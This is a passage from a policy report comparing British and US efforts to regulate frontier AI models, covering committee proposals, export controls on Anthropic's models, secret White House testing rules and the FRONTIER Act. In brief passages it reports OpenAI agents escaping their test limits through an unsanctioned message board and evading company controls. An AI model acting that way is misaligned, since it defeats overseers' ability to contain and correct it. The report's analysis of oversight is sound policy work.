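| Internal deployment, training and containment | Rules that apply inside the company, before any release |
| Safety evidence before release | A duty to submit evidence, or a full approval power |
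| Incident reporting | A duty to report, with a deadline |
| Restricting or halting deployment | A stop order |
| Irreversible release | Stricter conditions for publishing a model's weights |
| Liability and redress | Rules on who pays and how victims claim |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report dangers |

Most of these measures depend on the first. A regulator that can stop a release still needs to know how much danger justifies stopping it. When the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, everyone referred to "Critical", a threshold OpenAI had defined for itself. A law could replace it with a public threshold, but legislators would have to define that threshold precisely enough for a court to apply and broadly enough to cover abilities no model has yet shown.

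Requiring safety evidence before release would shift the burden of proof from the institute to developers. Under voluntary testing, the institute has to find a danger before anyone considers a delay. If developers had to show that a model was safe, a model that nobody had managed to test properly could not yet be released. The most capable models might never meet that requirement, given the institute directors' doubts about current safety techniques. A workable law would probably require evidence on named risks, such as cyberattacks, rather than general proof of safety.

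British law would have most difficulty regulating what happens inside a laboratory. In July OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to the House of Commons letter to Narayan about the incident. Britain can stop a company from selling a dangerous product to British customers, but a research model that stays in a California laboratory is not on sale in Britain. Parliament could make safe conduct in the laboratory a condition of selling the company's other models there. British officials would then have to judge work they could see only with help from the company and perhaps the US government.

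Open-weight models raise a similar problem. The committee notes that Chinese developers' models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Parliament cannot stop a company in China from publishing weights. It could restrict how British businesses use them, but criminals would ignore the restriction.

Whistleblower protection is much cheaper, and it would help with every other item on the list, because a regulator can't act on dangers it doesn't know about. The former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who gave evidence in October gave MPs information that no British official could have required their employers to disclose. But a British statute would mainly protect people who work in Britain, and most leading developers do much of their research elsewhere.

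The committee does not expect regulation of this kind to be enough. It suggests that Britain may also need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. A general duty to prevent harm covers dangers that nobody foresaw when drafting the rules. British health and safety law already places a comparable duty on employers. However, courts often settle what a general duty requires only after somebody has been hurt, which is a drawback when the harm could be catastrophic.

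### Who would hold the powers

The institute depends on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and the committee wants to protect both. This is a good reason to give the legal powers to a separate regulator. The institute's scientists could then keep working closely with developers, who would not be handing their unreleased models to people who might later fine them.

ControlAI would instead turn the institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This is attractive because the institute already has the specialists. The plan placed the new regulator under the technology department, which no longer exists. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, also wants legal powers over models, and argues that people who see the institute as a substitute for regulation misunderstand its purpose. Ritchie proposes measures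 ranging from better safeguards to preventing some models from being built.

Keeping the institute and the regulator separate would take some care. If the institute passed on every alarming result, developers would soon treat its testers as the regulator's investigators and share less with them. If it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests with a second team recruited from the same small pool. A statute could specify which findings the institute must hand over, such as any that crossed a published threshold, so that developers would know the terms before they supplied a model.

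The committee says that "Government, accountable to Parliament" must decide how much risk to accept, informed by research institutions. Developers currently make most of these decisions. Under the committee's principle, ministers would set the risk thresholds and a regulator could apply them to individual models. However, ministers could also raise a threshold after lobbying by a company that is about to cross it.

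Accountability to Parliament only partly protects against that, because ministers usually put technical detail of this kind into secondary legislation, which Parliament can reject but almost never amends. Accountability would work better if the law required ministers to publish each threshold in advance and explain any change to it. MPs could then see whether a change had followed a dispute over a particular model.

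### The human rights committee's wider regulator

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, had proposed a regulator with a much broader mandate. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about people whom AI may already be harming, such as women and girls in sexualised deepfakes, prisoners subject to profiling, and workers whom software flags for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The inquiry began in July 2025 and drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions.

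The committee found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but no single body coordinates them. It therefore called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo describes the regulator as an independent body able to pull systems off the market. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) notes that it would cover the entire AI supply chain, including the developer of a model, the firms that build products on it and the organisations that use those products.

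The strictness of the rules would depend on the risk. Rijo sets out the main levels:

- The law would ban some uses outright, including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. A public consultation would settle the exact list.
- Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them.
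- Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to exercise due diligence, to a degree that depended on their role and on how serious the risk was. The committee considers the EU's AI Act a useful starting point for these duties.
- Low-risk uses, such as shopping and planning social events, would face lighter requirements.

The committee also wants to ban the development and provision of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. It gives artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as examples. Such a ban would go further than a power to halt a particular model and would be difficult to apply. OpenAI's agents temporarily evaded the company's controls in July. A regulator would have to decide whether that made the underlying model illegal, and developers would want to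 know the answer before they spent billions on training.

The human rights committee's main contribution to the debate is on redress. If an AI system wrongly flags a warehouse worker for misconduct, the worker may not know that the employer used AI, and the employer may not know why the system produced the result. The developer's contract may also pass liability to the employer, who had no part in designing the system. The committee wants to hold responsible whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It would also require organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to explain fully what they use it for. Without that information, a right to compensation is of little use, because victims do not know that they have a claim.

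Such a wide mandate has drawbacks. The same regulator might have to investigate unfair recruitment software and decide within days whether a frontier model could attack the electricity grid. The two jobs need different staff, and a regulator with many objectives is harder for Parliament to judge. Lord Harper's preference for existing regulators is more persuasive for uses such as recruitment software than for frontier models, because equality and data protection law already apply to many of those uses. The committee would reply that gaps between regulators still leave some people unprotected. Parliament could answer both concerns by creating a small frontier regulator and having another body coordinate the rest, though neither committee proposes this in its summary.

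### The loss-of-access objection

Reynolds set out the government's objection in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He argued that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said that the matter was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thought Britain was limited in what it could do because frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

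The objection is serious. If Britain blocked a model because it could break into company networks, people in other countries could still use it to attack British companies. Those companies could not use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, as government departments have begun to do with AI. Constantin adds, citing the Guardian, that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Britain would then have weaker defences and know less about the threats it faced. Even the Commons committee accepts part of Reynolds's premise, since it describes most of the firms that build the leading models as outside British jurisdiction.

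Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally he is right, and Britain already does this with foreign cars and medicines. Whether developers would accept the terms depends on how much compliance would cost and how much they earn from British customers. New York will require developers to report serious incidents from January 2027, so sending a similar report to London would add little to their costs. A three-month approval process would be far more expensive, and a developer might well launch everywhere else first. Reynolds's objection is therefore strong against an approval power but weak against incident reporting or whistleblower protection. It has moderate force against compulsory testing, because several developers already supply models for testing voluntarily but might resent doing so on a regulator's timetable.

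Britain has also lost access without passing any law, first through the US export controls in June and then, reportedly, when Anthropic withheld a model from the institute. These episodes partly support Reynolds, because they show how easily a foreign company or government can cut off access. They also show that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee it.

The European Union's experience suggests that binding rules do not necessarily drive the main developers away. The EU has such rules for general-purpose models and can fine developers that break them. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, although the dispute had more to do with data protection than with AI safety. The next year OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models instead of abandoning the market. But the EU has about 450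 million people and Britain has fewer than 70 million, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain. British rules that closely followed the EU's would reduce this problem, because a developer that already complied with the EU's rules could reuse most of that work.

Ministers accept many of the committee's aims. Six days before the interview, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that developers should report incidents rapidly and that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong. In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham says that some people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed", and Byrne observes that the Prime Minister's principles echo his committee's report. Ministers and the committee disagree over whether to put these aims into British law. Burnham would rather seek global guardrails through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The committee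 also wants an international convention, and rules that applied everywhere would remove a developer's reason to avoid Britain. But the United States and China would have to agree, and Burnham called his principles only the start of a conversation.

Waiting also carries risks. Burnham told the same meeting that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may be due to better detection or more willingness to report. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called in a speech shortly before Reynolds's interview for testing before release to become the norm.

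Reynolds spoke before the government's formal reply to the Commons committee was due. Governments normally have two months to respond to a committee's report, so ministers have until mid-January 2027. Their reply to the human rights committee was due in mid-November, and it is unclear whether they met that deadline. A written reply would be more useful to Parliament than an interview, because ministers would have to address incident reporting, whistleblowers and redress separately from compulsory testing.

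### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government is adding some AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had already introduced for another purpose. The bill updates 2018 rules that protect essential services such as energy, water and health care, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. In its original form, the bill places duties on the organisations that attackers might target and on their suppliers. An AI developer would not fall under those duties merely because an attacker had used its model.

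In an October statement, Narayan promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services and said that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The government also planned to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

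Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, offers a more dramatic reading, in which the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The two accounts are compatible if the clause grants wide powers to investigate cyber incidents. Much would then depend on the secondary legislation.

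If Smith is right, the amendment is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said seven weeks later. A foreign developer that would leave Britain to avoid compulsory testing might also leave to avoid compulsory inspection. If the clause is narrower and lets officials investigate only after an incident, it is less likely to drive developers away, but it would leave most of the ten gaps open, including the lack of a power to stop a release. Even a broad version would probably leave out risks unrelated to cyber security, such as help with biological weapons, as well as the discrimination and privacy cases that concern the human rights committee. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said it will assess the bill's new protections against the evidence it hears on developers' safety testing and incident reporting.

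### The test scenario

A British regulator with the powers missing from the Commons committee's list could require the developer to hand over the model and keep it available after day 10. Testers could then repeat the disputed test even if the developer wanted them to leave. The regulator could issue a stop order before day 30 if ministers had already published a threshold and the finding crossed it. Without a threshold, the developer and the regulator would spend the remaining 20 days arguing about what counts as too dangerous.

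The human rights committee's scheme might prevent the release automatically, because the developer would need approval before offering the model in Britain if the regulator classed it as a high risk to human rights. The 30-day timetable would then no longer matter. A model that can break into company networks threatens the privacy of everyone whose data those companies hold, so it could qualify. But the developer could reasonably argue that Parliament had designed the category for uses such as profiling and facial recognition.

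The developer would risk a penalty if it defied an order. The human rights committee asks for "strong sanctions", and a fine of one per cent of turnover would come to €200 million. Britain could collect the fine only from the developer's assets in the country. The developer could also obey a British order in full and still release the model everywhere else.

The developer could ask a court to review the order, and Parliament might also create a full appeal to a specialist tribunal. Parliament would have to specify in the statute whether the order stayed in force during the case. If an appeal suspended the order, the developer could appeal immediately and release the model on day 30 as planned.

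A duty to report incidents would not ensure that anyone heard about the finding, because nobody has been attacked by day 10. The regulator would presumably tell ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre. It could confidentially warn the companies most at risk, but a public stop order against a well-known model would reveal that officials had found something serious.

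## US federal control of model releases without a dedicated statute

No US statute lets officials demand a frontier model for testing or forbid its release. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide by sending the company a letter under export law. The federal government otherwise relies on voluntary testing, under rules it refuses to publish.

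### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Its testing is voluntary, as in Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied models before release since 2024, and other leading developers have joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

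The centre's mandate combines safety testing with commercial promotion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out plans for it to test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, examine Chinese models and track the progress of AI. The plans also call for it to speed up innovation and promote American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". These aims conflict if a test result would delay an American product, and the plans do not rank them.

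Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's total funding at about $15 million, including part of a government loan. It estimates that even a limited centre doing basic evaluations would need $26 million a year. The administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027. There seems to be no public count of the centre's staff.

A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.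 He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. A statute would make the centre harder for a future president to abolish, but would not by itself require developers to submit models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order's central decision is whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes that decision based on classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consultative role. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

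The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building qualified. If so, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, who could use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers did. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public might wait longer.

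Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to the legal website Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation.

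### Eighteen days of export controls

An "is-informed" letter is a confidential notice from the Commerce Department telling a specific company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, and a public rule frequently follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department sent one that applied to AI models.

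- On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It had to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.
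- On 16 June Bloomberg published the letter. Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties but had not explained why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
- On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) questioned Lutnick about what appeared to be a significant new use of export law.
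- On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the restrictions.
- On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that the letter left unexplained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.
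- On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Access returned on 1 July.

A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

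Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government has not published its evidence. In February and March it had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, so some observers suspected retaliation. A published explanation would have let people check whether Commerce would have treated another developer's model the same way.

Other agencies did not review the decision beforehand. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had told a House committee that no review was required.

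### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require licences for items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second was an odd basis for restrictions on every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter identified no military-intelligence use.

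A more basic difficulty is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access, a power its sponsors evidently thought the department lacked.

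Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This could transfer some of the technology without anyone copying the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply would probably fail. Export rules treat the release of source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they exclude object code, the version that a computer runs, even though people can, with effort, partly reconstruct source code from it.

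Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. This is plausible for a model that can write working attack code, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. Three days after the letter, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts murky.

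### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, and no public order required it to wait, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

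Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, and makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argues that the government now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who can use it early and determines when the public gets it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request carried an implied threat.

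Some conservatives agree with Conner, whose think tank leans left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge. Its author predicted such a regime when Trump signed the order.

The administration's defenders reply that the order disclaims licensing and that a developer that never submits a model breaks no law by releasing it. They also note that the export controls covered two models for less than three weeks, and that OpenAI called its limited launch a "short-term step". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says the order standardises something developers already did, such as OpenAI's programme giving trusted defenders early access to its models.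 The framework also leaves out open-weight models, including advanced Chinese ones (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), an exemption that would be unusual in a licensing system.

The power the government has actually used is closer to a stop order than an approval power. But after 12 June, a company with a model that is good at hacking would take a large commercial risk by ignoring the government. The practical effect for the most capable closed models is therefore close to licensing.

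It also lacks the protections that a licensing law could give developers, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The James Madison Institute opposes a statutory system as well, because it expects any central checkpoint to become a tool of political power. It proposes that developers share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which requires no new law. This would avoid a formal checkpoint but would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

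Mayer Brown suggests a more limited improvement. Once Commerce had identified the technical features that worried it, it could publish a general export control covering every model with those features. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, but it would still be unclear whether remote access is an export.

### The undisclosed testing rules

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and explained it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. The officials said they would not publish it. The companies taking part include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

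Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who described them to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in the review, which would make it harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision.

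Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use, but gives the government little view of what happens earlier in development. Such a review would probably have missed the research model behind most of July's Hugging Face break-in.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. It is much harder to justify secrecy about who makes the decision, how long it may take and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, made a similar point in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Secrecy may also reduce participation, since companies that were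 not at the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little.

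The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused that too, withholding all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the documents:

| Records | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
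|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute and protection for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 pages | Protection for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming partners cleared for early access | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity statute and commercial confidentiality |

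The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That might be true of a list of partners, which could show attackers who has a powerful model. The risk is a less convincing reason to withhold every sentence of a seven-page framework that officials have already explained to several companies. The index also gives Conner's argument some support, because the messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was still clearing partners months after the dispute with Anthropic ended.

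Congress has learned little more than the public. The executive order does not require agencies to notify Congress when they review a model or ask a developer to delay one. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to Conner. Individual members cannot force an answer, although a committee can issue a subpoena. Kessler testified about the export controls at a budget hearing, after Lutnick had lifted them. Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and require disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model.

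### What a court could review

Legion's lawsuit could have led a court to decide whether remote access to a model is an export. Legion argued that the June restrictions went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that another statute protects the models as "informational materials". Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the question remains open. A short restriction can therefore do considerable damage to a business and end before a judge rules on it.

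Export control decisions are also harder to challenge in court. People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court cancel a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much less likely to win by arguing that they used their powers for bad reasons.

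Anthropic's separate lawsuit over the supply-chain designation shows why access to the government's reasons matters. The government had to give the court the record it had based its actions on. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described that record as "slim". No court examined the reasons for the June export controls in this way.

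The voluntary framework gives a developer even less to challenge, because its requests are not binding. In Protect Democracy's case, however, a judge can read the withheld documents privately and decide whether each exemption applies. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and the law strongly protects confidential legal advice. The public might therefore obtain part of the framework without learning which law the government thinks supports it.

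### The test scenario

American export law would be most useful if the developer in the scenario were American, and so foreign only to the other governments in this comparison. CAISI or the NSA would have the model because the developer had supplied it, and neither could demand further access after day 10. But Commerce could send the developer an is-informed letter that same day, as it did to Anthropic, without waiting for a published threshold or another agency's consent.

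The letter would not necessarily stop the whole release. Export controls apply to foreign users, and Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell them apart from foreign users in time. A developer with 20 days left might check its users' identities in time to launch in the United States on day 30. An American criminal could then use the model against American companies. The developer's American staff could also continue to use and train it internally.

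No other government could restrict the model so widely. A British order could remove it only from the British market, while the June letter covered foreign users everywhere. The letter's wording also covered British government testers, because they are foreign nationals. Allies therefore have reason to worry about the framework's terms, and one of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

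If the developer were French, the United States would have less control. US export rules might apply if the company ran the model on American servers, but they would do little about a model offered to people in the United States from servers in France. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses separate powers over imported technology, which require officials to identify a foreign adversary. Those powers would apply much more readily to a Chinese developer than to a French one.

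The statute allows criminal fines of up to $1 million for each violation of an export order and prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals. If prosecutors counted each foreign customer as a separate violation, the total fine could be serious even for a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros.

The developer could go to court or ask Commerce to reconsider, but the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. Commerce could send its letter and reasons to the developer alone, or give no reasons. The companies at risk would have no right to hear about the finding. The public might learn of the order only if the developer announced it or somebody leaked the letter.

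## Bills for a US federal AI regulator

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but several members worked on bills in 2026. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before most kinds of court challenge could begin. It would also displace much of the state law covering frontier developers. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

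### The main proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. In November Trahan revised the plan to create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

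Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much simpler bill in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. CFO Dive reports that the department could instead order a company to slow a system down. Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in and the export controls on Anthropic's models as reasons for the bill.

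The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published it on 19 November and asked experts for comments before finishing the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill will include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It does not name the agency that would hold these powers.

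Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal agencies to lead the testing of frontier models. She would bring in the national laboratories and experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes a similar approach. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers and check the safeguards during model development.

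Anthropic has also tried to shape the law. On 10 June it published a framework that would let governments block deployments posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The export controls on its own models came two days later. Anthropic has since shown lawmakers a draft bill.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were close to a bill of their own in September. In one set of talks, disagreements with Anthropic put an agreement among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce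 Department a continuing power to block models.

| Proposal | Form | Who would act | Trigger | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend development, release or internal use |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Bill | Homeland Security | Capability to cause "catastrophic harm" | Slow or shut down a system |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Federal government, agency unnamed | Serious and immediate danger | Stop a model in an emergency |
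| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Policy paper | Federal examiners | The model's hazard level | Require safeguards and inspect them inside the company |
| Anthropic's June framework | Policy paper | Government | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Block or delay a release |

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It divides their developers into three groups by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

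| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
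| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the department would need a new act of Congress to cover them. Anthropic's June framework would begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's figure, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

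The licensed assessors, called independent verification organisations, would do most of the detailed supervision. Each very large developer would choose its own assessor, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. The developer would have to give the assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate.

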